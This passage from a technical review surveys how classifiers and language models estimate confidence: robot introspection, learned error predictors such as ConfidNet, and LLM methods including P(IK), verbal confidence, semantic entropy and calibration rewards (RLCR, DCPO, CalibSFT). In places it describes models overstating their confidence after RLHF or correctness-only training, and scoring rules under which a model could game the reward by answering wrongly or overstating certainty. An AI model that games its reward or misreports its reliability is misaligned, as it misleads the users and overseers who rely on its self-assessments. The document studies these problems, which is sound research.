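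The practical harm is also uncertain. In the digit experiment, wider networks were slightly better at telling digits from clothing, even though their epistemic uncertainty was lower overall. Mutual information can therefore still rank inputs correctly when its absolute level is too low. Extracting smaller models from large pretrained image classifiers improved detection of likely errors in some cases but worsened calibration. Kirsch did not test language models, so it is not known how much the collapse affects the adapter methods, which also rely on disagreement among versions of one large network.

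## How can a network be trained to predict its own errors?

One approach is to collect cases in which a system failed and train a network to predict future failures. A Bayesian neural network doesn't need these cases, because its uncertainty comes from disagreement among weight settings. Roboticists have tried both approaches and call both "introspection".

### Introspective capacity

Grimmett, Paul and colleagues (2013), a robotics group at Oxford, introduced the idea of a classifier's introspective capacity in *Knowing When We Don't Know*. They define it as the classifier's ability to moderate overconfident answers by assessing how qualified it is to judge a given input. In practice, they want a classifier that is confident when it is right and highly uncertain when it is wrong.

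This matters because robots choose actions by weighing how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Suppose hitting a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. A robot that minimizes its expected loss will then drive on only if the probability of a pedestrian is below about 0.1%. If its classifier wrongly labels the road clear but assigns a 30% probability to a pedestrian, the robot stops and nobody is hurt. If the classifier assigns 0.01%, the robot drives on. A simple count of errors would treat these two mistakes as equal.

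Grimmett and colleagues propose that a classifier should be less certain about inputs farther from its training data. Many classifiers don't behave this way. A support vector machine, for example, picks a single boundary between two classes and converts an input's distance from that boundary into a probability. An input far from the boundary gets high confidence even if the training data contained nothing like it. A Gaussian process classifier instead averages the predictions of all the boundaries that plausibly fit the training data. These boundaries lie close together near the data but spread out farther away, where their conflicting predictions move the average toward 50%.

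In the longer *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues (2016) compared seven classifiers. Three were Gaussian processes, including the informative vector machine, which reduces computation by using only part of the training data. The other four were two SVMs, LogitBoost and a random forest. LogitBoost builds simple decision trees in sequence, each focused on the earlier trees' mistakes, while the random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees.

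All seven classifiers were trained to tell stop signs from "lorries prohibited" signs, and each got a perfect score on 400 new examples. They were then tested on five other kinds of road sign, for which both available answers were wrong. The measure of uncertainty was entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, which for two classes equals entropy in bits. The test was repeated 40 times for each sign with fresh samples of data. The table gives each classifier's average uncertainty over the five signs, and its averages for the signs with the least and most uncertainty.

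| Classifier | Average uncertainty | Lowest sign | Highest sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, linear | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Gaussian process, non-linear | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Informative vector machine | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Random forest | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.90 |
| SVM, non-linear | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| SVM, linear | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| LogitBoost | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

So classifiers with identical accuracy handled unfamiliar input very differently. An entropy of 0.02 corresponds to about 99.8% confidence in a label that cannot be right. But even an entropy of 0.72 corresponds to about 80% confidence, so the Gaussian processes were still overconfident, though less so.

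The best performers were therefore Bayesian. A Gaussian process defines a probability distribution over functions, much as a Bayesian neural network defines one over weights. Rabiee and Biswas (2023) note in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* that an infinitely wide, single-layer Bayesian neural network is equivalent to a Gaussian process. They add that Gaussian processes are hard to use for complex perception mainly because the computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples.

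The 2016 paper also reported that the classifiers that average over many boundaries made better decisions in simulated driving tasks with traffic lights, pedestrians and cars. Grimmett and colleagues later published a correction because a setting in the SVM software had kept the SVMs from returning probabilities between about one in a million and 0.25%, which made some of their mistakes look more confident and more serious than they should have. After fixing this, they described the Gaussian processes as only "slightly more introspective" than the SVMs and found no tangible difference in decision making. None of the real classifiers avoided catastrophic decisions on all three datasets except the random forest, which did so by giving uncertain predictions for everything.

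As Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge, the distance proposal also has a weakness, because the classifier measures distance in its own transformed version of the data, where a new kind of object may land close to familiar ones. In one of their tests, the 70 km/h speed limit sign produced the least uncertainty of the unseen signs, which they attribute to its resemblance to the "lorries prohibited" sign.

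Some roboticists stayed with the Bayesian approach. In *Introspective Robot Perception using Smoothed Predictions from Bayesian Neural Networks*, Feng, Durner, Triebel and colleagues (2021) replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network and approximated its posterior with dropout and the Laplace method. Others stopped relying on the classifier's own uncertainty and studied its past failures instead.

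### Learning from past failures

A self-driving car often travels the same streets, and its pedestrian detector tends to fail in the same places. A bicycle rack, for example, may trigger a false alarm on every trip. *Learn from experience* (Gurău, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used this regularity by treating the detector as a black box and recording its successes and failures at each point on a route. A correct detection counted as a success, and a false alarm or missed pedestrian as a failure.

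The record at each place is a probability distribution over the detector's success rate there. It starts out flat, with every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n observations with k successes, it becomes

Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

where Beta is a standard family of distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. Eight successes and two failures give Beta(9, 3), which has an average of 75%. The car hands control to a human if the success rate is too likely to be below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 60% and equal costs for both kinds of wrong decision, the car would drive itself at this place, because the probability of a rate below 60% is only about 12%. At a place with no record that probability is 60%, so it would hand over.

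This is Bayesian inference, much like estimating the bias of the unknown coin. But the posterior is over how often a detector succeeds at one place, not over the detector's weights.

Such a record requires knowing when the detector failed, and labeling thousands of images by hand would be impractical, so Gurău and colleagues used a laser scanner. A separate program found pedestrians in the laser data, and any disagreement between it and the camera-based detector counted as the detector's error. The car needed the laser only while they built the record. They checked the method against human labels for 3,627 pedestrians and found a strong correlation. The laser program missed some pedestrians that the camera had found, so some of the errors recorded for the detector were probably the laser program's.

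One study tested a system that decides whether a car should drive itself or hand over control. The tests used 60 km of driving in Milton Keynes, England, covering the same route eight times over six months. One version of the system used all past observations from nearby places, and another used only those from trips when the place had looked similar, for example in the same lighting. With the simpler of two detectors, and with the car driving itself for half of the route, the location-only version wrongly kept driving in 18.4% of cases, compared with 15.9% for the version that also matched appearance. Both versions made fewer mistakes overall than always driving or always handing over.

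In one configuration, the car switched between human and automatic control about once per meter on average, too often for any driver to follow. Gurău and colleagues also did not compare their records with the detector's own uncertainty, because they saw no way to compare the two like for like.

Rabiee and Biswas generalized this approach under the name introspective perception. They train a second network that takes the same sensor data as the perception system and predicts the distribution of that system's errors. Earlier error predictors mostly gave a yes-or-no forecast of failure and needed people to label examples of failure in advance. Rabiee and Biswas get their labels from two kinds of consistency check:

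- **Across sensors.** A robot estimates distances from a pair of cameras, and a more accurate sensor measures the same distances. The difference is the cameras' error. Only a few robots in a fleet need the expensive sensor, and the second network can then predict errors for the rest.
- **Over time.** As a robot moves, it observes the same object repeatedly and its estimate of the object's position improves. The later estimate can therefore serve as an approximate answer key for the earlier one.

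Training then minimizes the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the second network's predicted error distribution and the distribution of the collected errors. For distance estimation, the network takes a small patch of the camera image and outputs the probabilities of four outcomes: a correctly detected obstacle, a correctly detected clear path, a false obstacle and a missed obstacle.

In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, this kind of training also helped a robot that tracks its position by following visual features from one image to the next. The second network learned to rate features on the robot's own shadow, shiny surfaces, lens flare and pedestrians as unreliable, without being given a list of such problems.

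Rabiee and Biswas see two advantages of an error predictor over Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles. The predictor can be small and runs only once per input. It also works with perception systems that have no learned weights, for which a distribution over weights would make no sense. But if the perception system changes substantially, its errors may change too, and the predictor then needs further training.

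Despite the name, these predictors are not introspective in Section 1's sense. Gurău and colleagues use location and appearance, and Rabiee and Biswas use raw sensor data. Neither method uses anything that happens inside the system whose errors it predicts, so an outside observer with the same data could make the same predictions.

### Buying hints at a price

In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks*, DeVries and Taylor (2018) built the error predictor into the classifier. They compare their method to an exam in which students may ask for hints but lose a few marks for each one. To get the best score, students should ask for hints only on questions they would probably get wrong, so the number of hints they request indicates their confidence.

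The network has two outputs that share the same internal features. One gives the usual class probabilities p, and the other gives a single number c between 0 and 1, which serves as the confidence. During training, the network receives a hint in the form of a blend between its own prediction and the correct answer y, which has probability 1 for the true class and 0 for the others:

p′ = c × p + (1 − c) × y

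At c = 1 the network gets no help, and at c = 0 it gets the whole answer. The loss that training minimizes is

L = −log p′(true class) − λ log c

The first term penalizes a low probability for the true class after the hint. The second term penalizes using the hint, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. Without the second term, the network could bring its loss to zero by always choosing c = 0.

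Suppose λ is 0.5 and the network gives the true class a probability of only 20%. Without a hint, the loss is −log 0.2, or 1.61. With c = 0.5, the blended probability rises to 60%, which reduces the first term to 0.51, and the hint adds a penalty of 0.35. The hint therefore lowers the total loss from 1.61 to 0.86. If the network already gives the true class 95%, the same hint reduces the first term by less than 0.03 and still adds 0.35.

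For a fixed probability p of the true class, the loss is smallest at

c = λ / ((1 + λ)(1 − p))

or at c = 1 if the formula gives more than 1. In the 20% example, the best value of c is 0.42 when λ is 0.5 but only 0.11 when λ is 0.1. The network's prediction is the same in both cases, so c does not directly estimate the probability of a right answer. It can still rank answers from less to more reliable, but turning it into a percentage would take a separate calibration step.

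DeVries and Taylor needed three adjustments to make training work. The network tended toward c = 1 for every input, so they set a target for the average of −log c, raising λ when the average was above the target and lowering it when the average was below. The network also sometimes relied on hints instead of learning difficult distinctions, so they made hints available for only half of the examples in each training step. Finally, they altered the training images heavily, by cropping them, flipping them and masking parts of them, so that the network would keep making some mistakes.

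After training, the network gets no hints. Its class probabilities give the answer and c gives the confidence. DeVries and Taylor tested whether c could distinguish familiar images from unfamiliar ones, which is a different task from distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. They trained three network designs on CIFAR-10 and used a mixture of other photographs as the unfamiliar images. The AUROC was between 0.953 and 0.971 for c, compared with between 0.929 and 0.941 for the top softmax probability. Classification accuracy hardly changed.

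They also compared c with ODIN, a method that rescales the softmax scores and slightly alters each image before testing it. When they altered the images in a similar way for their own method, it did better than ODIN in five of six settings. They did not compare it with Monte Carlo dropout, so their results don't show whether a learned confidence output is better than an approximate Bayesian one.

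### ConfidNet and the probability of the true class

*Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (Corbière, Thome and colleagues, 2019) introduced ConfidNet, a small network that attaches to a trained classifier and predicts the probability that the classifier gives to the true class.

A network can be trained to predict the probability that a classifier gives to the true class. Suppose a classifier gives two photographs the same probabilities: 60% for a cat, 30% for a dog and 10% for a bird. The first photograph shows a cat and the second shows a dog. The top probability is 60% for both, so it cannot separate the right answer from the wrong one, whereas the probability of the true class is 60% for the first photograph and 30% for the second.

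This works because the top probability is high by construction, whether the answer is right or wrong. The true-class probability comes with two guarantees:

- If it is above 1/2, the answer is right, because no other class can have a higher probability.
- If it is below 1/K, where K is the number of classes, the answer is wrong, because the top class always has at least 1/K.

Between these limits, right and wrong answers can overlap. With three classes, a probability of 40% may be the highest, or another class may have 45%. Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap in practice. They think this may be because modern networks are overconfident and seldom spread probability evenly across classes.

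The catch is that nobody knows the true class when the classifier is in use. ConfidNet therefore has to learn to predict this probability, as follows:

1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way, then freeze its weights.
2. For each training example, record the probability c* that the classifier gives to the true class.
3. Feed the classifier's last internal features into ConfidNet, which has five layers and outputs a number ĉ between 0 and 1. Train it to minimize the average of (ĉ − c*)².
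4. Copy the classifier's feature-extracting layers and fine-tune the copy together with ConfidNet. The original layers continue to produce the answers, so these do not change.

ConfidNet can predict errors better than the top probability only if the internal features contain information about errors that the top probability does not reflect. If the two photographs in the example produced identical features, ConfidNet would give them the same confidence.

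Its output can also differ from the probability of being right. Suppose a classifier in a two-class problem gives its answer a probability of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. The target c* is then 0.8 when the answer is right and 0.2 when it is wrong, and the output with the lowest expected squared error is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. As with the hint method, the output is more useful for ranking answers than as a percentage.

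Corbière and colleagues compared ConfidNet with the top probability and with Monte Carlo dropout on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), everyday objects (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100) and street scenes (CamVid). Besides AUROC, they report the area under the precision–recall curve for errors (AUPR-Error). This measures the fraction of flagged answers that are wrong as the system flags more answers, so it is more sensitive than AUROC when errors are rare.

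| Dataset | AUROC, top probability | AUROC, dropout | AUROC, ConfidNet | AUPR-Error, top probability | AUPR-Error, dropout | AUPR-Error, ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, simple network | 0.971 | 0.972 | 0.978 | 0.377 | 0.382 | 0.574 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.986 | 0.987 | 0.988 | 0.351 | 0.385 | 0.459 |
| SVHN | 0.932 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.482 | 0.439 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.915 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.454 | 0.464 | 0.499 |
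| CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.861 | 0.863 | 0.720 | 0.726 | 0.737 |
| CamVid | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.485 | 0.494 | 0.505 |

ConfidNet has the highest AUPR-Error in every row, but the gains are large only on the digits. On AUROC, it practically ties with dropout on CIFAR-10 and leads by less than one percentage point everywhere else. The inventors ran these tests themselves, so independent benchmarks are a better guide to how much such margins matter.

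In comparing ConfidNet with dropout, Corbière and colleagues measured dropout's total uncertainty rather than the epistemic part alone. They point out that the entropy of the averaged prediction ignores which class is the true one, so a right answer with a 65–35 split and a wrong answer with a 35–65 split get the same score. In one pair of house-number images, dropout gave nearly identical scores to a wrong answer and a right one, while ConfidNet gave them 0.449 and 0.894. But the plain top probability also separated this pair, at 0.596 and 0.816. The comparison shows that ConfidNet is somewhat better than one common use of dropout, but it provides little evidence about the disagreement between dropout samples.

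Researchers still use both designs. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) includes DeVries and Taylor's score among its methods for detecting failures and unfamiliar inputs. Kadavath and colleagues' P(IK) head and the more recent probes apply the same idea to language models.

### Too few errors, and the wrong ones

An error predictor needs errors to learn from, but a good classifier makes few, and a large network may make none on its training data. DeVries and Taylor found that when errors were scarce, their confidence output started to assign low confidence to easy images, so they made the training images harder.

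A network makes more mistakes on examples it hasn't trained on, so held-out data can give an error predictor more mistakes to learn from. Corbière and colleagues tried this by setting aside 10% of the training data for ConfidNet. On MNIST with the simple network, AUPR-Error fell from 0.573 to 0.334. A classifier with 97% accuracy makes only about 180 mistakes on 6,000 digits, which leaves little to learn from. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier got about a third of the held-out images wrong, AUPR-Error rose slightly, from 0.737 to 0.739. Setting aside more data would provide more errors but leave less for training the classifier.

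The scarcity of errors is also a reason to predict the true-class probability instead of a right-or-wrong label. In tests by Corbière and colleagues on CIFAR-10, AUPR-Error was 0.499 with the true-class probability and 0.480 with the label. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) explains that the true-class probability carries more detail about each example, which helps most when errors are few. For example, two correct answers with probabilities of 51% and 99% get the same label, although the first was close to being an error. A larger predictor does not seem to help. *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), a follow-up on ConfidNet, found that adding layers did not change the predictor's performance.

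A classifier's remaining errors on its training data may also be unrepresentative of its errors on new data. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of new images. ConfidNet therefore learned mostly from examples the classifier had already fitted, although users need warnings about examples it has not fitted.

New kinds of error are even harder to predict because past data contains no examples of them. Rabiee and Biswas acknowledge that their error predictor, like any learned model, can fail on inputs unlike its training data. Their remedy is to have robots keep collecting data wherever they work, which makes unfamiliar inputs less frequent but doesn't help the first time one appears. Gurău and colleagues' record returns to a flat distribution at a place the car has never visited, but it has no such safeguard against a new object at a familiar place.

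Grimmett and colleagues' distance proposal avoids this problem in principle, because a classifier can be uncertain about unfamiliar input without having failed on anything similar. But Grefsrud and colleagues found that the uncertainty of ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout does not reliably increase far from the training data. Some newer error predictors try to combine the two approaches by learning to estimate epistemic uncertainty directly.

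## How does a language model come to state its confidence?

A language model can read its own answer back and judge it, whereas an image classifier needs an extra network to predict its errors. Researchers can therefore get a confidence figure by asking the language model for one. A figure that depends on whether the answer is right is harder to get, so researchers have tried asking better questions, comparing repeated answers, and training models with rewards for accurate confidence.

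### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues turned self-assessment into a multiple-choice question. The model first answers a question such as "Which river flows through Vienna?" A second prompt repeats the question, gives the model's answer ("the Danube") as a proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. They take the probability that the model assigns to the letter A as its confidence and call it P(True).

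P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, but reasonably well calibrated with twenty. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for code and math word problems than for short answers. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than from larger ones, perhaps because a capable model's mistakes are more plausible.

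A model must be trained to estimate P(IK), the probability that it knows the answer. For each question, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right, the training set included 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The output head fits these labels best by predicting 20/30, or 67%.

The head worked well on the kind of question it had trained on and unevenly on other kinds. After training only on trivia, the largest model's head had an AUROC of 0.864 on new trivia questions, but only 0.606 on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage. Its Brier score on LAMBADA was 0.431, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 50%. Adding LAMBADA and two other tasks to the training data raised its AUROC on LAMBADA to 0.853 and lowered its Brier score to 0.108.

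P(IK) can be high even when a model picks its answer at random. About three quarters of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 are composite, so a model that is asked for a composite number and picks from that range at random will be right about 75% of the time. Kadavath and colleagues credit this example to the AI researcher Owain Evans.

### Asking for a number

Kadavath and colleagues also tried having the model state P(IK) as a percentage, but saw no major gains in early experiments. In 2022, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans successfully fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic questions, using its measured accuracy as the target.

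Most later work skipped the training and used a prompt, such as:

> Answer the question, then give the probability from 0% to 100% that your answer is right. Question: Which city was Australia's seat of government before Canberra?

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 53 papers on verbal confidence and found that 78% relied on prompting. In two of the best-known, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that the confidence stated by chatbots could be better calibrated than their token probabilities, whereas Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that models remained overconfident across a range of prompts.

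The wording around a question can affect a model's stated confidence as much as the question itself. Ulmer and colleagues asked several commercial chatbots the same 250 trivia questions in different roles, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. Calibration varied drastically between roles. They suspect this is partly due to training data. In newspaper text, for example, "100%" is very common because people use it to express certainty.

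A more recent approach, *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026), tells the model that it will score +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for "I don't know". If the model has probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is 2p − 1, so it should answer only if p is above 70%. The scores exist only in the prompt, and the model's weights do not change. The prompt also asks for a confidence figure and lists a few principles, such as telling the truth.

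With no special instructions, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of a set of questions about obscure facts, and 53% of those answers were wrong. With the I-CALM prompt, it answered 56% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. Ranking answers by ordinary verbal confidence and keeping the same number from the top did slightly better, with 32% wrong. The payoffs in the prompt did reduce expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.172 to 0.104. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the full prompt did better on both error rate and calibration.

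### What preference training does to confidence

One stage of chatbot training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This process does not reward accurate probabilities.

Kadavath and colleagues found that a model's token probabilities looked badly miscalibrated after RLHF. Dividing its raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. In a choice between two options, this lowers a probability of 99% to 86%. Since the same temperature worked on all three tests, RLHF seemed to have exaggerated the model's confidence without destroying the information in it.

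Tian and colleagues found that RLHF made token probabilities less calibrated but confidence stated as a number more calibrated. RLHF seems to make confidence expressed in words less calibrated. According to Ulmer and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observed that chatbots rarely hedge after RLHF, and that when they do comment on their certainty, they tend to use phrases that express confidence. Reward models scored plain statements higher than statements with phrases expressing confidence, and gave negative scores to hedged statements, so people's apparent dislike of hedging became part of the training signal.

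All these results concern chatbots from before reasoning models became common. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and developers train them largely on problems with checkable answers, giving a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess therefore gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model gains nothing by admitting ignorance instead of guessing wrong. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics. Its average confidence on a set of competition problems rose from about 88% to above 98%, though it still got most of them wrong.

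### Agreement between answers

Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence without asking the model to state it. They ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measure how often the answers agree. If eight out of ten samples give the same answer, the output consistency is 80%.

The difficulty is deciding what counts as the same answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are:

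1. Sample several answers to the question.
2. Use a second language model to check whether each of two answers implies the other. If so, put them in the same group.
3. Add up the probability of the answers in each group, or simply count them, to get a probability P(m) for each meaning m.
4. Calculate the entropy −Σ P(m) log₂ P(m) over the meanings.

Suppose we sample ten answers to the question "Who was the first US president?" and get "George Washington" four times, "Washington" three times, "It was George Washington" once and "John Adams" twice. Treating every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.85 bits. Grouping the answers by meaning leaves eight for Washington and two for Adams, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

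Checking whether sampled answers agree cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it in all ten samples, which gives an entropy of zero. Sampling ten answers also takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

### Distilling ten samples into one number

If repeated sampling is informative but takes a lot of compute, a model might learn to state in one attempt the confidence that ten attempts would indicate. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested this on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, after publicly registering the plan and the criteria for stopping.

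The model stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of 1,000 trivia questions but got only 57.2% right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. A linear probe on its middle-layer activations reached 0.837, so the network contained information about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 other trivia questions and converted the number of right answers into a target confidence. Zero right answers became 5%, one became 15%, and so on up to 95% for ten. Cacioli then trained the model on the most common answer to each question, followed by the target. Under the registered plan, training used only the 1,107 questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model falsehoods.

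This failed. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell by 7.6 percentage points, which met the plan's criteria for stopping. The filter had removed nearly all the questions with low targets. Most of the remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could do well in training by always stating high confidence.

Cacioli then ran an unregistered version with all 2,000 questions, including those with wrong answers and low targets. AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from matching the targets to the questions.

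The repaired model was still poorly calibrated. It stated either 5% or 95% on nearly every question, but its answers were right 22% of the time when it stated 5% and 77% of the time when it stated 95%. These extreme values probably reflect the targets, since the model had got 85% of the training questions either right all ten times or wrong all ten times. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 points, almost exactly as much as with the filter, so training on wrong answers was probably not the main cause of the drop.

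Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten-sample signal itself, but that signal is a count of how many samples are right, which requires the answer key. The score is therefore not a fair measure of how well plain agreement between samples, which can be computed without the key, would perform. The result also comes from one small model and one training run, and needs a registered replication.

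### Rewarding honest confidence

Reinforcement learning does not need a target for each question. The model makes several attempts, each ending in an answer and a stated confidence, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more likely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, scored each attempt by adding a Brier penalty to the usual reward for a right answer:

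R = y − (c − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 − 0.1² = 0.99 | 0 − 0.9² = −0.81 |
| 60% | 1 − 0.4² = 0.84 | 0 − 0.6² = −0.36 |

Stating 90% confidence instead of 60% raises the score by 0.15 if the answer is right and lowers it by 0.45 if it is wrong. Stating 90% therefore gives a higher expected score only if the answer has more than a 75% chance of being right.

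A model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating the true probability that it is right. If that probability is p, the model earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, which grows with p. It could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence, but it would then earn exactly 0, which is never more than p².

Not every proper scoring rule has this property. If a logarithmic penalty replaces the Brier term, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores 0, which is better. Damani and colleagues show that the penalty has to be bounded.

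*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) interprets the formula in terms of users deciding whether to accept an answer. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if the stated confidence c is at least some threshold t, and scores an accepted answer as y − t and a rejected one as 0. Integrating the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives cy − c²/2, which is half of R. The reward therefore favors confidence figures that are useful to both cautious and incautious users.

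Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the needed paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence to answer. They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions and on six other sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. The separate classifier in the table is a second language model of the same size, trained to predict the first one's errors.

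| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Other sets, accuracy | Other sets, ECE | Other sets, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness reward, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

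The Brier term almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was still 21 percentage points. When answers contradicted each other, the model still gave them confidence figures that added up to more than 100%.

RLCR also has the model write an analysis of its uncertainty before stating a number, but most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. On HotpotQA, asking the correctness-only model for the same analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model had an ECE of 0.09 even without the analysis.

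### Does calibration cost accuracy?

Later studies disagree about how much RLCR reduces accuracy. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with each reward and tested it on five sets of mathematics problems. On the 2024 AIME competition, accuracy was 40.0% with the correctness reward and 32.8% with RLCR. They argue that training for accuracy conflicts with training for calibration whenever a model is overconfident. Training for accuracy makes right answers more likely, and because right answers tend to come with higher confidence, average confidence rises too. Training for calibration, however, rewards lower confidence in an overconfident model.

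Averaged over the five sets, the gap was much smaller, at 57.4% against 56.5%. The correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it did not have to state its confidence, so asking for confidence seems to have lowered scores more than the Brier reward did.

Ma and colleagues' method, DCPO, applies one reward to the reasoning and answer and another to the confidence figure, so neither directly affects the other. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, compared with an ECE of 0.139 for RLCR.

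DCPO's confidence reward, however, is improper, like the unsquared penalty in Section 1. It penalizes the absolute difference between the stated confidence and a target that mixes the model's success rate on the question with the result of the current attempt. If the success rate is 70% and the two parts have equal weight, the target is 85% for a right answer and 35% for a wrong one. A model that cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones then has an average penalty of 0.21 if it states its true success rate of 70%, but only 0.15 if it states 85%.

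In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that RLCR did not reduce accuracy with the same Qwen model. On eight sets of mathematics problems, accuracy was 64.2% with the correctness reward and 65.3% with RLCR. They used a different training framework and mostly different tests, and it isn't clear which difference explains the result.

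*CALIBER* reports the largest loss in accuracy. A 30-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics with a version of RLCR scored less than one point lower on new mathematics problems than a counterpart trained only for correctness. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 42.8%, compared with 59.9% for the counterpart. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such drop. The loss therefore seems to be small on familiar tasks but hard to predict on others.

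### Models that rarely say "20%"

Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model already does at least occasionally. Wang and colleagues sampled answers from three models that had not been trained for calibration. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. RLCR raises or lowers the probability of a confidence figure in proportion to how often the model already states it. A model that almost never states 20% is therefore unlikely to learn to state it, even where it would be the better figure.

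Qwen3-8B still tended to state a few high confidence values after RLCR. From an easier to a harder set of mathematics problems, its accuracy fell by 39.1% but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which 437 steps of RLCR-style training on trivia left a larger Qwen model's average confidence between 91% and 93%. The settings for that training had received little tuning, but supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced ECE to 0.031.

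Wang and colleagues' solution, CalibSFT, is a round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Training then uses equal numbers of answers at each target, so low confidence appears as often as high. The model learns to state confidence from all the answers but learns reasoning only from the right ones, which avoids the dilemma that led Cacioli to filter out the wrong answers.

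With this preparation, RLCR's ECE fell from 14.5 to 8.6 percentage points on mathematics and from 31.2 to 18.2 on general questions. Accuracy rose slightly on both. Fine-tuning without the reinforcement learning also lowered the model's stated confidence and reduced ECE, but on general questions that confidence became worse at distinguishing correct answers from errors, with AUROC falling from 0.657 to 0.612.

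### Before and after answering

P(IK) and P(True) measure different things even for the same question. A model asked for its confidence before it starts can use only the question, so the quantity to estimate is

P(correct | question)

After it has finished, it can also use what it wrote:

P(correct | question, reasoning, answer)

A model's chance of solving a problem is the average probability that an attempt is correct, taken over all the attempts it might make. Suppose a model has a 75% chance of solving a problem, but halfway through one attempt its equations contradict each other. Its confidence in that attempt should then fall well below 75%, although its chance of solving the problem on a fresh attempt is still 75%.

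*CALIBER* has the model state both figures and trains each on its own target. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and solves it six times. The target for the first figure is 75% in all eight attempts, and the target for the second is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two. The reward adds two Brier terms to the reward for a right answer, plus a reward for following the required format:

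R = y + [1 − (before − success rate)²] + [1 − (after − y)²] + format

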